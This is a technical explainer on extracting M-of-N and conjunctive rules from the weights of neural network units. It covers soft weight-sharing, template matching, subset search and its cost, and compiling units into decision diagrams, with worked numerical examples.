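They solved this by inverting hidden units with a positive bias, which fire when all their inputs are off. Inverting a unit means reversing the signs of its bias and of all its incoming and outgoing weights, then adjusting the biases of the units that receive its signal. For example, the hidden unit in Rumelhart and colleagues' trained XOR network fires when neither input is on. Its weight to the output unit is −9.4, and the output unit's bias is 6.3. After inversion, the hidden unit fires when at least one input is on, its weight to the output unit becomes +9.4, and the output unit's bias becomes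 6.3 − 9.4 = −3.1. The network's outputs stay the same, but the output rule no longer contains "not H".

Inversion makes the rules easier to read but doesn't create clusters. To create them, Craven and Shavlik (1993), in *Learning Symbolic Rules Using Artificial Neural Networks*, combined MofN with a training method called soft weight-sharing.

### Soft weight-sharing

In *Simplifying Neural Networks by Soft Weight-Sharing*, Nowlan and Hinton (1992) wanted to make networks perform better on new cases, not to extract rules. A common way to do this is to add a penalty for complexity to the error that training reduces. The simplest such penalty, weight decay, pulls every weight towards zero. Soft weight-sharing instead pulls the weights towards several values, which it learns along with the weights.

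It models the weights as a mixture of Gaussians, or bell curves. Each curve j has a centre μⱼ, a width σⱼ (its standard deviation) and a mixing proportion πⱼ, which sets how much it contributes to the mixture. In Craven's notation, training minimises

cost = λ × error − Σᵢ log(Σⱼ πⱼ pⱼ(wᵢ))

where pⱼ(wᵢ) is the height of curve j at weight wᵢ, and λ sets the balance between fitting the examples and keeping the weights simple. A weight near the peak of a tall curve costs little, while one stranded between curves costs a lot. The penalty pulls each weight with a force of

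Σⱼ rⱼ(wᵢ) × (μⱼ − wᵢ) / σⱼ²

Here rⱼ(wᵢ) is the responsibility of curve j for the weight: πⱼpⱼ(wᵢ) divided by the total of the same quantity over all the curves.

For example, suppose two equally weighted curves are centred at 1 and 6, each with a width of 0.5. A weight of 1.4 belongs almost entirely to the curve at 1, which pulls it down with a force of 0.4 / 0.25 = 1.6. If that curve narrows to a width of 0.25, the force rises to 6.4. A weight of 3.5, halfway between two curves of equal width, is pulled equally in both directions, so the training examples determine which way it moves.

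As the weights that a curve accounts for move closer together, the curve becomes narrower and taller, which lowers the penalty and pulls the weights together more strongly. The curves start out wide so that the grouping stays flexible while the network is still learning the task.

Nowlan and Hinton's *Adaptive Soft Weight Tying using Gaussian Mixtures* tests soft weight-sharing on two problems, which produced very different patterns of weights. In one, the network received a random string of ten bits and a copy shifted by one place, and had to classify the shift as left or right. With only 100 training examples, ordinary backpropagation got 67.3% of the test cases right, while soft weight-sharing with ten curves got 97.1%. The final weights formed five distinct peaks, none of them at zero, which is close to what MofN needs.

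The other problem was to predict the yearly number of sunspots from the numbers for earlier years. Soft weight-sharing again did better than the alternatives, but this time the final mixture was close to two curves centred at zero, one narrow and one broad. MofN could probably delete many of the weights under the narrow curve, but the broad curve pulls weights together only weakly, so it would leave the larger ones scattered.

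People can still read informal rules from such a network. University of Toronto lecture notes on the sunspot problem label the hidden units with rules, for instance that the sunspot number will be low if it was high nine years ago and low one or three years ago. These labels are looser than M-of-N rules because they don't define "high" and "low".

More recently, researchers have used soft weight-sharing to compress deep networks. Clustered weights take less storage because many connections share a value, and connections whose weights cluster at zero can be removed.

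Towell and Shavlik expected soft weight-sharing to reduce the clustering problem but not eliminate it, so they also planned to cluster weights periodically during training. Nowlan and Hinton's standard method groups weights across the whole network, but MofN only requires similar weights within each unit. Craven and Shavlik therefore gave every hidden and output unit its own set of five curves.

Craven then compared extraction on networks trained with and without soft weight-sharing. On NETtalk, a task based on the pronunciation of English text, soft weight-sharing reduced the total number of antecedents by 108 on average, or about 15%. The number of rules rose from 16.0 to 17.5, and their accuracy hardly changed. On the promoter task, it made essentially no difference to the accuracy or readability of the rules, which surprised Craven. MofN therefore seems to depend less on specially clustered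 weights than Towell's experience with conventional networks had suggested, although two tasks are not much evidence.

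## How does template matching pick a rule from the weights?

Template matching takes every rule of a chosen kind, works out what a unit's weights would be if the unit computed that rule, and picks the rule whose weights are closest to the unit's actual weights. It therefore always returns a rule, although that rule may not be a good one. MofN instead simplifies the unit's weights until it reaches a rule or, failing that, a weighted sum.

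A weight template is a pattern of weights that represents one rule. It fixes the proportions of the weights but not their scale, because multiplying all the weights and the bias by the same positive number never changes whether a unit fires.

### RuleNet

Templates first appeared in RuleNet, a network that McMillan, Mozer and Smolensky described in 1991 in *Rule Induction through Integrated Symbolic and Subsymbolic Processing*. RuleNet learned to rewrite strings of four symbols. A typical rule is "if the first symbol belongs to category W and the third to category Y, swap the first two symbols, replace the third with an a and keep the fourth", which turns abcd into baad. The training data contained only strings before and after rewriting, so the network had to learn the categories as well as the rules.

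Each rule had its own condition unit, which received a signal between 0 and 1 for every category in every position of the string. A condition could be one category in one position, or an AND or OR of two of these. With p as the free scale, the templates for these conditions were:

| Condition | Weights | Bias |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | p on A, zero elsewhere | −0.5p |
| A or B | p on A and on B, zero elsewhere | −0.5p |
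| A and B | p on A and on B, zero elsewhere | −1.5p |

One active input can overcome a bias of −0.5p, but a bias of −1.5p takes two. Other templates described the weights that sort symbols into categories and those that copy symbols to the output.

RuleNet used the templates while it was still learning. It started with a single rule and trained for 500 to 5,000 passes through the examples. It then replaced the weights with those of the nearest templates, added another rule and resumed training. It repeated these steps until its rules covered all the examples. In one run with five rules to find, RuleNet had two rules covering 24.5% of the examples after 8,000 passes. It had three rules after 12,000 passes and all five after 20,000.

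McMillan and colleagues compared RuleNet with two other kinds of network on four sets of rules, training each network on about 5% of the possible strings. RuleNet rewrote every test string correctly, while the others rewrote between 7% and 35% correctly. The test favoured RuleNet because the examples came from the kind of rule it was built to represent. On a language task, identifying the role of each noun in a sentence (such as the person acting or the tool used), RuleNet found six rules that gave the right answer for 84% of 1,307 test sentences.

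### Templates for M-of-N rules

McMillan's templates had at most two antecedents, and none of them could be negated. In work that ran until 1999, Alexander and Mozer extended the idea to M-of-N rules of any length and applied it to ordinary networks after training. They coded inputs as −1 and +1. In that coding, the template for an M-of-N rule has:

- a weight of p for each plain antecedent and −p for each negated one
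- a weight of zero for every input that the rule does not mention
- a bias of (1 + N − 2M)p

To see where the bias comes from, suppose that j of the N antecedents are true. Each true antecedent adds p to the sum and each false one subtracts p, so the total is

jp − (N − j)p + (1 + N − 2M)p = (2(j − M) + 1)p

This equals +p when exactly M antecedents are true and −p when only M − 1 are true. The bias puts the switching point halfway between these two cases.

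For example, the template for "2 of {I1, not I2, I3}" in a unit with four inputs has weights of p, −p, p and 0 and a bias of 0. Requiring all three antecedents would change the bias to −2p, and requiring only one would change it to 2p.

### Measuring the fit

To compare a template with a unit, we need the value of p that brings them closest together. Alexander and Mozer measured closeness by squared distance, which is the sum of the squared differences between the template's weights and the unit's, including the bias. If c stands for 1 + N − 2M and the template's signs agree with the unit's, the best value is

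p* = (sum of |wᵢ| over the N inputs in the rule + c × b) / (N + c²)

and the squared distance that remains is

d² = (sum of all squared weights + b²) − (sum of |wᵢ| over the N inputs in the rule + c × b)² / (N + c²)

The template with the smallest d² provides the rule. The rule's extraction error is d² as a percentage of the sum of the unit's squared weights and squared bias.

Multiplying all the unit's weights and its bias by ten leaves the extraction error unchanged but makes p* ten times larger, so Alexander and Mozer looked at p* separately. If the unit matches its template exactly, the sums nearest to zero are +p* and −p*. With a sigmoid stretched to run from −1 to +1, a p* of 5 keeps every activation within about 0.013 of −1 or +1. A p* of 0.5 allows activations of about ±0.24, so the rule would describe the unit as on or off when its activation is well between the two.

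### Why a few candidates are enough

A rule with N antecedents can use any N of the k inputs, negate any of them, and set M to any number from 1 to N. This gives 2k × 3^(k−1) possible rules in total, which is 393,660 for ten inputs and more than 46 billion for twenty.

Alexander proved in a 1994 master's thesis that nearly all of these can be ignored when inputs are −1 or +1. The reasoning is short. Let sᵢ be the sign that a template gives to input i. Multiplying out the squared distance gives

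d² = (sum of all squared weights + b²) − 2p(sum of sᵢwᵢ over the N inputs in the rule + c × b) + p²(N + c²)

For given values of M, N and p, the choice of inputs and signs affects only the sum of sᵢwᵢ, and a larger sum means a smaller distance. Two results follow:

- **Copy the signs.** Each term sᵢwᵢ is largest when sᵢ matches the sign of the actual weight, which makes the term equal to |wᵢ|.
- **Use the largest weights.** With matching signs, the sum is largest when the rule uses the N inputs with the largest weights, ignoring sign.

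This holds for every positive p, including the best one. That leaves one template for each pair of M and N, or 55 for ten inputs.

The sign of the unit's bias rules out nearly half of the remaining templates. Every M-of-N template has a mirror image, (N + 1 − M)-of-N, with the same weights and the opposite bias, so "1 of 3" mirrors "3 of 3". The one whose bias has the same sign as the unit's is closer to the unit, so the other can be skipped. A template such as "2 of 3" is its own mirror image and has a bias of zero, so it is never ruled out this way.

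The number of candidates is now about k²/4 + k/2, which is 30 for ten inputs and 110 for twenty. If we consider only plain ANDs and ORs, there are at most k candidates.

Consider a unit with weights of −4, 0, 1 and 5 on inputs I1 to I4 and a bias of 3. There are 216 possible rules, but only six candidates:

| Rule | c | p* | d² | Extraction error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| I4 | 0 | 5.0 | 26.0 | 51.0% |
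| 1 of {I4, not I1} | 1 | 4.0 | 3.0 | 5.9% |
| 1 of {I4, not I1, I3} | 2 | 2.3 | 14.4 | 28.3% |
| 2 of {I4, not I1, I3} | 0 | 3.3 | 17.7 | 34.6% |
| 1 of {I4, not I1, I3, I2} | 3 | 1.5 | 23.2 | 45.5% |
| 2 of {I4, not I1, I3, I2} | 1 | 2.6 | 17.2 | 33.7% |

(I2 has a weight of zero, so "not I2" would fit equally well in the last two rules.)

The best match is "not I1 or I4". Its template has weights of −4, 0, 0 and 4 and a bias of 4. The template differs from the unit by 1 in three places, so the squared distance is 3. The rule is also exactly right, because the unit's sum is at least 1 whenever I1 is off or I4 is on, and at most −5 otherwise.

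### When the nearest weights give the wrong rule

The two theorems guarantee that the search finds the nearest template. They do not guarantee that the nearest template behaves most like the unit.

Suppose a unit has weights of 5, 2 and 2 and a bias of 0. When I1 is on, the sum is at least 5 − 2 − 2 = 1, and when I1 is off, the sum is at most −1, so the unit computes exactly I1. But the template for I1 alone has weights of 5, 0 and 0, and its squared distance from the unit's weights is 2² + 2² = 8. The template for "2 of {I1, I2, I3}" has weights of 3, 3 and 3, and its squared distance is 2² + 1² + 1² = 6. Template matching therefore picks the 2-of-3 rule, which is wrong for two of the eight input patterns, those where I2 and I3 agree with each other but not with I1.

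The distance counts every difference in the weights, including differences that never affect whether the unit fires. The weights on I2 and I3 are large enough to affect the distance but too small to override the weight on I1. The extraction error of 18% is some indication of a problem here, but the correct rule would have a higher error, 24%.

Odense and d'Avila Garcez (2020), in *Layerwise Knowledge Extraction from Deep Convolutional Networks*, kept the short list of candidate rules but changed the way of choosing between them. Their method copies the signs of the weights, sorts the inputs by weight and tries every combination of M and N. It then runs each rule on a set of input cases and counts how often its output differs from the unit's. For the unit with weights of 5, 2 and 2, "I1" would match the unit in every case, so the method would choose it.

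Their score can also include a complexity penalty based on how long the rule would be if written out as conjunctions. For one unit in an image classifier, the most complex rule they show is 5-of-13. A mild penalty reduced it to 3-of-4, and a heavy one reduced it to a single antecedent, with about five times the error of the 5-of-13 rule.

Odense and d'Avila Garcez state that sorting by weight leads to the best M-of-N rule if every combination of input values can occur. This isn't guaranteed when inputs are correlated. For instance, a unit might have a bias of 0 and weights of 5, 4 and 4 on inputs I1, I2 and I3, with I2 and I3 always equal. Their combined weight of 8 always outweighs I1's 5, so "I2" would be a perfect rule. The search never tests it, because I1 has the largest single weight. It can still find "2 of {I1, I2, I3}", which gives the right answers but is longer than necessary.

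This way of scoring needs input cases to test, whereas Alexander and Mozer's distance requires only the weights.

### Rules inside rules

Alexander and Mozer added augmented templates for nested rules. An augmented template combines an M-of-N rule with further antecedents that either must all be true or are each enough on their own. For example, the output unit of the hand-built XOR network has the nested rule "at least 1 of {input 1, input 2}, and not H".

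The additional antecedents need larger weights than the others. In an AND, where they must all be true, a single false one has to keep the unit off even when all N antecedents of the M-of-N part are true, which takes a weight of (N − M + 1)p. In an OR, where each is enough on its own, a single true one has to switch the unit on even when none of the N antecedents is true, which takes a weight of Mp. Template matching then subtracts the total of these additional weights from the usual bias in an AND and adds it in an OR.

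For the XOR output unit, N is 2 and M is 1, so the template has weights of p, p and −2p and a bias of −p. The hand-built unit had weights of 1, 1 and −2 and a bias of −0.5. In −1/+1 coding these become 0.5, 0.5 and −1, with the bias still at −0.5, which matches the template exactly with p = 0.5. (The low p reflects how close to zero this network's sums are.)

Including augmented templates raises the number of candidates to 150 for ten inputs and 1,250 for twenty. Templates could be nested more deeply, since a single unit can also compute some rules with more than two levels, but Alexander and Mozer did not try this in their first paper.

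Even with more templates, the nearest one can be the wrong rule. For the unit with weights of 5, 2 and 2, two augmented templates, "I1 or (I2 and I3)" and "I1 and (I2 or I3)", tie for nearest with a squared distance of 5. Each is wrong for one of the eight input patterns. Both are better than the 2-of-3 rule, but the correct rule is still the farthest of the four from the unit.

### 0/1 inputs and grouped inputs

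RuleNet's condition units received 0/1 signals, and many ordinary networks do too. An M-of-N template for 0/1 inputs has the same weights as before, but its bias is (0.5 + R − M)p, where R is the number of negated antecedents. The rule about copying signs no longer holds, because reversing an antecedent's sign changes R and so moves the template's bias. If that brings the bias closer to the unit's, it can make up for the wrong sign.

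With 0/1 inputs, a search that copies the signs of the weights can miss the nearest rule of a given form. For a unit with weights of −10 on I1 and 1 on I2 and a bias of 8, the two-antecedent OR rule "not I1 or not I2" has a squared distance of 61.2, compared with 65 for "not I1 or I2", even though the weight on I2 is positive. The rule "not I1" is better than both, with a squared distance of only 8.2, and is exactly right. Because the signs can't simply be copied, 0/1 inputs leave many more templates to check, so Alexander and Mozer concentrated on −1/+1 coding.

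Converting the unit to −1/+1 coding restores the shortcut, but it can also change the answer. The same unit then has weights of −5 and 0.5 and a bias of 3.5. The nearest template is now "not I1 or I2", at a squared distance of 10.5, compared with 12.5 for "not I1". The unit's behavior hasn't changed, but template matching now replaces the correct rule with one that is wrong when both inputs are on. The extraction error does rise from 5% to 28%, which serves as a warning.

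Inputs that come in groups also complicate matching. A colour, for example, might have one input each for red, yellow and green, of which exactly one is on. Suppose these are 0/1 inputs with weights of 1, 5 and 1, and the bias is −3. The unit fires only for yellow, but its weights do not quite fit the template for "yellow", which has only one nonzero weight. We can move the group's smallest weight into the bias, as NN2Rules does, without changing when the unit fires. The weights become 0, 4 and 0 and the bias becomes −2, which exactly matches the template for "yellow" with p = 4.

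McMillan and colleagues allowed for this by giving each group in a template its own adjustable constant, which they added to all the group's weights and subtracted from the bias. With −1/+1 inputs, the correction depends on the group's size. If exactly one of a group's g inputs is on, subtracting 1 from every weight raises the weighted sum by g − 2, so the bias has to fall by g − 2.

Some groups of inputs are ordered. To diagnose breast tumours from nine measurements, Alexander and Mozer gave each measurement several inputs that switch on one after another as its value increases, like the marks on a thermometer. A large weight on one of these inputs can then represent a condition such as "thickness above 3". They also kept the weights into the hidden units positive because of the nature of the measurements.

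### Symbolic rules or weighted sums

MofN returned a weighted sum for the earlier 5-of-10 unit because it put the unit's weights of 5.0 and 4.7 into separate clusters. Template matching avoids this failure. After conversion to −1/+1 coding, the nearest simple template for that unit is "5 of 10", with an extraction error of 2.2%.

The opposite happens when a unit has two kinds of input. In Towell and Shavlik's example, the weights are 5.1 on B, C, D and E and 3.5 on X, Y and Z, and the bias is −10. MofN's three rules describe this unit exactly. The nearest simple template, again after conversion, is "3 of {B, C, D, E, X, Y, Z}", which agrees with the unit on 122 of the 128 input patterns. It misses the six in which exactly two of B, C, D and E are true and X, Y and Z are all false. In those, the weighted inputs add up to 10.2, just enough to overcome the bias.

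This rule has an extraction error of 2.7%, less than half that of "not I1 or I4", which was right in every case. Extraction error measures how well the weights match. Finding out how often the rule and the unit agree still requires comparing their answers.

Alexander and Mozer expected Towell and Shavlik's method to give more accurate results, but to need far more computation and to rely on the training examples. They also questioned whether its rules were fully symbolic. One rule for "minus 35" in the promoter network was a weighted sum of seven counts, with both positive and negative weights. Their own method described promoters with a single rule that requires at least 5 of 13 listed letters in the DNA sequence, though it was less accurate. A weighted sum is closer to what the unit does, but it is harder to reason about because a reader has to work out which combinations of counts are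 large enough.

### Training networks to fit the templates

Recent work has returned to RuleNet's approach of moving the weights towards templates during training, usually with templates for AND and OR only. *pix2rule* (2021) describes a unit that calculates its bias from its weights instead of learning it separately. For an AND of −1/+1 inputs, the bias is the largest absolute weight minus the sum of all the absolute weights. If all N weights have size p, this gives p − Np, the same bias as in Alexander and Mozer's template for an AND. An OR uses the same value with the opposite sign.

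*Neural DNF-MT* (Baugh, Dickens and Russo, 2025) used these units to train agents whose behaviour can be read as rules. The biases start at a tenth of their full strength and grow during training, because a network may fail to learn any rules if they start at full strength. A penalty pushes the weights of the OR units towards −6, 0 or 6. After training, a threshold sets small weights to zero and rounds the rest to −6 or 6, so each AND unit becomes one conjunction.

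Rounding can change what a unit does, for much the same reason as in the example with weights of 5, 2 and 2. Baugh, Perreault and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Neural Disjunctive Normal Form Models*, describe an AND unit with weights of −6, −2, −2, 2 and −6 and a bias of −12. The best rounding makes all five weights equal in magnitude, so the rule requires inputs 1, 2, 3 and 5 to be off and input 4 to be on. The original unit also fires when exactly one of inputs 2, 3 and 4 differs from this pattern, so the rule covers only one of the four input patterns that make the unit fire.

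They solve this by splitting such a unit into several conjunctions. In a unit with this kind of bias, a rule can omit a set of conditions if their weights add up to less than half the largest weight. Here the limit is 3, so a rule can omit any one of the conditions with a weight of 2, but not two of them. This produces three rules with four antecedents each, which together match the unit exactly for −1/+1 inputs. In effect, the split reintroduces the subset search that the network was trained to make unnecessary.

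An augmented template describes the same unit in one line, "2 of {not I2, not I3, I4}, and not I1, and not I5". The extraction error is 1.2%, and the rule is exactly right. Simple templates do worse. The nearest one requires I1 and I5 to be off and two specific conditions from the other three to hold. The choice of those two is arbitrary because the three weights are equally large, and the rule covers only two of the four patterns.

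Leandro (2026), in *Łukasiewicz Neural Networks Extended*, trains networks until every weight is −1, 0 or 1. With 0/1 inputs, a unit is exactly an AND if its bias is 1 minus the number of positive weights, and exactly an OR if its bias equals the number of negative weights. One of his training methods reached whole-number weights in all ten runs on the third MONK's problem, but in none of ten on a breast cancer task. Two other methods always produce whole numbers, but they can leave units that are neither ANDs nor ORs, such as a unit with three weights of 1 and a bias of −1, which computes "2 of 3". Leandro tries splitting each such unit into different trees of two-input units and keeps the tree whose outputs are closest to the original unit's, so he doesn't have to judge a rule by its weights.

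## How does the cost grow with the number of weights?

The computation needed to read a unit depends on whether we want a single rule, a search that finds every minimal rule, a written list of those rules, or a compact description of everything the unit does. It grows at very different rates for these four tasks as k, the number of weighted inputs, increases.

Suppose a unit has 228 inputs, each with a weight of 1, and a bias of −113.5, so it fires when at least 114 inputs are on. Finding one minimal rule is easy because any 114 inputs will do, but there are about 2.3 × 10⁶⁷ such rules, far too many to find or write out as conjunctions. The whole unit can still be described by the single rule "at least 114 of the 228 inputs are on."

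The table compares the methods for units with 10, 20 and 228 inputs, the last being the number of input units in the promoter network. A decision diagram is a flowchart of yes-no questions about the inputs.

| Task and method | What the figures count | k = 10 | k = 20 | k = 228 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One shortest rule, by sorting the weights | comparisons, about k log₂ k | 33 | 86 | 1,786 |
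| One M-of-N rule, by template matching | candidate rules, k²/4 + k/2 | 30 | 110 | 13,110 |
| All minimal rules, by blind search | sets of conditions, 2ᵏ | 1,024 | 1,048,576 | 4.3 × 10⁶⁸ |
| Rules with at most four antecedents, by blind search | sets of conditions | 385 | 6,195 | 112 million |
| Writing out all minimal conjunctions, worst case | conjunctions | 252 | 184,756 | 2.3 × 10⁶⁷ |
| M-of-N rules from three clusters of about equal size | combinations of counts | 80 | 448 | 456,533 |
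| Whole function as a decision diagram, any weights | nodes, on the order of 2^(k/2) | 32 | 1,024 | 2.1 × 10³⁴ |
| The same, with whole-number weights from −9 to 9 | nodes, at most k(9k + 1) | 910 | 3,620 | 468,084 |

### Blind search

For a unit with k inputs, a blind search tries all 2ᵏ sets of conditions that the signs of the weights allow. At a billion sets per second, a computer would need about a microsecond for 10 inputs, a millisecond for 20 and more than 10⁵² years for 228.

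In the promoter network, exactly one of the four inputs for each DNA position is on. This leaves 4⁵⁷ possible sequences, or about 2 × 10³⁴, which is still far too many to try.

A cap on antecedents changes the kind of growth. The number of sets with at most c conditions is

C(k, 1) + C(k, 2) + … + C(k, c)

where C(k, c) is the number of ways to choose c things from k. For a fixed c, the sum grows roughly as kᶜ/c!, which is polynomial and not exponential. With Saito and Nakano's cap of four, the same computer would get through the sets for 228 inputs in about a tenth of a second. Raising the cap to five multiplies the work by 45, and a cap of eight would take about two days. None of these caps would find a rule for the 114-of-228 unit.

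SUBSET uses branch and bound, which saves a lot of work when a few large weights decide the outcome. The search is still long for some units because they have an enormous number of minimal rules to find.

### How long the list can get

If all k weights have the same magnitude and the unit fires when at least M conditions hold, every choice of M conditions is a minimal rule. There are C(k, M) such rules. This number is largest when M is about half of k, where it is close to 2ᵏ/√(πk/2). For 228 inputs, the divisor is about 19, so even a search that examined only the minimal rules would still check about one nineteenth of all 2ᵏ subsets.

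Unequal weights can't make the list longer than C(k, k/2) rules when k is even. No minimal rule contains all the conditions of another, and Sperner's theorem gives this number as the maximum size of a collection of sets with that property.

No other choice of conjunctions can make the list shorter. Consider an input pattern in which exactly M of the conditions hold. A conjunction that covers this pattern can't require any of the other conditions, since they are false. It must require all M that are true, because with fewer it would also cover patterns in which the unit is off. Each of the C(k, M) patterns therefore needs its own conjunction, and any method that lists fewer conjunctions will leave some of these patterns uncovered.

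M-of-N rules avoid this growth by changing the notation. Odense and d'Avila Garcez measure the complexity of an M-of-N rule as M × C(N, M), the total number of antecedents in the equivalent conjunctions. The 5-of-13 rule that Alexander and Mozer extracted for promoters would become 1,287 conjunctions with 6,435 antecedents in total.

The same mathematics appears in the study of voting, where a motion passes if the weights of its supporters add up to at least a quota. In *Characterization of threshold functions*, Freixas, Freixas and Kurz (2016) describe the United Nations Security Council by giving each of the five permanent members a weight of 7, each of the other ten members a weight of 1, and setting the quota at 39. A unit with these weights would have a bias of −38.5. A motion needs all five permanent members, because without one of them the other votes add up to at most 38. It also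 needs four of the other ten. There are C(10, 4) = 210 minimal winning groups, so a list of conjunctions would have 210 rules with nine antecedents each. MofN would find two clusters and check 6 × 11 = 66 combinations of counts. Only one combination is minimal, and it gives the rule "all five permanent members and 4 of the other ten".

### Finding the rules by sorting

Listing all the minimal rules takes at least as long as writing them out, but a method can avoid long searches between one rule and the next. Marques-Silva, Gerspacher and colleagues (2020) showed how to do this for linear classifiers in *Explaining Naive Bayes and Other Linear Classifiers with Polynomial Time and Delay*. A linear classifier adds up weighted features and chooses one of two answers depending on whether the total exceeds zero, so a unit with a hard threshold at zero is also a linear classifier.

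In the subset search, a set of conditions is sufficient when the magnitudes of its weights add up to more than a fixed total, −b plus the magnitudes of all the negative weights. The smallest such set can be found by taking the weights with the largest magnitudes first until their sum exceeds that total. This works because each condition adds exactly one antecedent to the rule. The task resembles a version of the knapsack problem in which one must reach a target value using items with the smallest total size. In the general problem, items can differ in size, which makes it NP-hard, meaning that computer scientists expect no algorithm to solve every case in polynomial time.

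To see why, suppose a shortest rule leaves out the largest weight. Replacing one of its conditions with the one for that weight keeps the length the same and can't lower the sum. We can repeat this for the second-largest weight and so on, until the rule consists of the largest weights. Sorting the weights is the slowest part and takes time proportional to k log k.

For example, a unit might have weights of 6 on A, 4 on B, 3 on C, −3 on D and 1 on E, and a bias of −5. The fixed total is 5 + 3 = 8. The two largest weights add up to 10, which exceeds 8, so "A and B" is a shortest rule.

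To find the other rules, the algorithm goes down the sorted list and tries both taking and omitting each condition. It records a rule as soon as the sum exceeds 8, and it abandons a branch if even all the remaining weights could not bring the sum above 8:

| Taken | Omitted | Sum | Highest sum still possible | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A, B | none | 10 | | rule |
| A, C | B | 9 | | rule |
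| A, not D | B, C | 9 | | rule |
| A | B, C, not D | 6 | 7 | abandon |
| B, C, not D | A | 10 | | rule |
| B, C | A, not D | 7 | 8 | abandon |
| B | A, C | 4 | 8 | abandon |
| none | A, B | 0 | 7 | abandon |

The unit has four minimal rules, and the algorithm finds them without comparing them with each other. The last condition added to a rule always has the smallest weight in that rule, and the sum was too low without it. Removing any other condition would lower the sum by at least as much, so every rule is minimal.

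The algorithm also never enters a branch that contains no rules, so after sorting, the time between one rule and the next grows at most in proportion to k. Marques-Silva and colleagues call the delay log-linear because they include the initial sort. The delay is polynomial either way, so the total time depends mainly on the number of rules.

Their result concerns the classifier's answer for one given input. If A and D are off and B, C and E are on, the example unit fires with a sum of 3. Since A is off, the three rules that mention A don't apply, and the only minimal explanation is "B and C and not D".

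We can get all of a unit's rules from the input vector most favourable to it, which has every positively weighted input on and every negatively weighted input off. Minimal rules contain only conditions of these two kinds, so they all hold for this vector. A minimal explanation of why the unit fires on this vector is a minimal set of conditions that guarantees firing whatever the other inputs do, which is the definition of a minimal sufficient subset. The minimal explanations for this one vector are therefore the unit's complete set of minimal rules. If the unit doesn't fire even for this vector, it never fires and has no such rules. Similarly, the least favourable vector gives the rules for when the unit is off.

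Marques-Silva and colleagues tested the algorithm on naive Bayes classifiers, which add up one score for each feature, trained on 37 datasets. They asked for up to a million explanations for each of 94,174 cases. No case took more than 12 seconds, and the average was 0.23 seconds. The average case had more than 29,000 explanations, far more than anyone would read. SUBSET's limits on the number of rules may have been necessary in 1993 to keep the search manageable, but today the stronger reason for such limits is to keep the rules few enough for a person to read.

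### What MofN and template matching cost

Towell and Shavlik estimated the cost of most of MofN's steps for a network with u units, k links into the average unit and n training examples. They used O-notation, in which O(k²) means that for large k the cost grows no faster than in proportion to k²:

- Clustering the weights takes O(u × k²) time.
- Deleting clusters takes O(n × u × k) time.
- The other steps take O(u × k) time each, apart from retraining the biases.

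The computation needed for clustering grows quadratically with the number of weights because it compares every pair. A unit with 228 weights has 25,878 pairs. Sorting would also help, because the closest clusters are always next to each other when sorted by magnitude.

Towell and Shavlik describe MofN as "approximately cubic" in the number of links to each unit, compared with exponential for SUBSET, although none of the growth rates above is cubic in k. The cubic estimate probably comes from the retraining, which uses backpropagation. They could not analyse its running time precisely, but in a note they cite Geoffrey Hinton's suggestion that backpropagation usually takes O((u × k)³) time in practice, which is cubic in k when the number of units is fixed.

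Retraining takes less computation than this suggests, because it changes only the biases and MofN has usually deleted more than 90% of the links by then. If the cubic estimate holds, training with a tenth of the links is a thousand times faster. The promoter network, for example, would go from about 3,000 links to fewer than 300.

The O(u × k) estimate seems too low for the simplification step when a unit keeps many clusters. With 20 inputs, two clusters of ten have 11² = 121 combinations of counts, five clusters of four have 5⁵ = 3,125, and ten clusters of two have 3¹⁰ = 59,049. The number of combinations grows polynomially with k if the number of clusters stays fixed, but exponentially with the number of clusters.

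Template matching takes less computation, and the amount is more predictable. After sorting the weights by magnitude, we can keep running totals and calculate the fit of each candidate in a fixed number of steps. Alexander and Mozer put the computation at O(k) for plain ANDs and ORs. The number of simple M-of-N candidates grows quadratically. With augmented templates, going from 10 to 20 inputs raises the number of candidates from 150 to 1,250, or about eightfold, which suggests cubic growth. Template matching can use so little computation because it looks for one rule that fits the weights well and doesn't try to reproduce the unit exactly.

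### Compiling a unit into a decision diagram

A decision diagram reproduces the unit exactly without listing the rules. It tests the inputs one at a time in a fixed order, following one branch if an input is on and another if it is off. Unlike the branches of a decision tree, these branches can rejoin. Once the first few inputs are known, only their running total matters for the rest, so branches with the same total can share a node.

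In the 114-of-228 unit, for example, the total after i inputs is the number of those inputs that are on, so it has only i + 1 possible values. The diagram therefore needs at most 1 + 2 + … + 228 = 26,106 nodes, although the unit has 2.3 × 10⁶⁷ minimal rules.

If the weights have no simple relation to each other, branches rarely reach the same total. In *On Tractable Representations of Binary Neural Networks*, Shi, Shih and colleagues (2020) give an upper limit of O(2^(k/2)) nodes for any weights, where k is the number of inputs. Halfway through the diagram, there can be at most 2^(k/2) branches. After that, the few remaining inputs can add only a limited number of different amounts, so many branches behave identically even if their totals differ.

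Shi and colleagues also note that compiling a unit exactly is NP-hard. A small example shows where the difficulty comes from. Suppose a unit has weights of 7, 11, 18 and 23 on its first four inputs, a weight of 0.5 on a fifth input, X, and a bias of −30.25. X makes a difference only if the weights of the other inputs that are on add up to exactly 30. This happens when the inputs with weights 7 and 23 are on and the other two are off, and X then changes the sum from −0.25 to +0.25. If we change the bias to −31.25, X never matters, because no combination of the four weights adds up to 31.

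Deciding whether X matters therefore means deciding whether some of the weights add up to an exact target. This is the subset-sum problem, which is NP-complete. With a finished decision diagram, we could quickly check whether X matters, so producing the diagram must be hard in general.

*Local vs. Global Interpretability* (2024) uses a similar construction to prove that it is coNP-hard to check whether knowing a given set of inputs always determines a unit's output, whatever values those inputs take. Checking a rule is much easier because the rule specifies the values, so one worst-case sum is enough.

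This hardness is consistent with the fast listing of rules. X matters exactly when it appears in at least one minimal rule. The sorted search produces rules quickly, but it may have to list exponentially many before reaching one that contains X.

### Whole-number weights

The subset-sum problem is hard only when the numbers are large. With small whole numbers, many combinations have the same total, so the decision diagram stays small. Shi and colleagues show that a unit with whole-number weights has a diagram with O(nW) nodes, which takes O(nW) time to build. Here W is the sum of the magnitudes of the weights and the threshold T, which is the bias with its sign reversed.

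The construction is a grid with one row for each input and one column for each possible running total. Each cell has two links to the next row, one to the same total if the input is off and one to the total plus the input's weight if it is on. Each cell takes a fixed amount of time to fill in.

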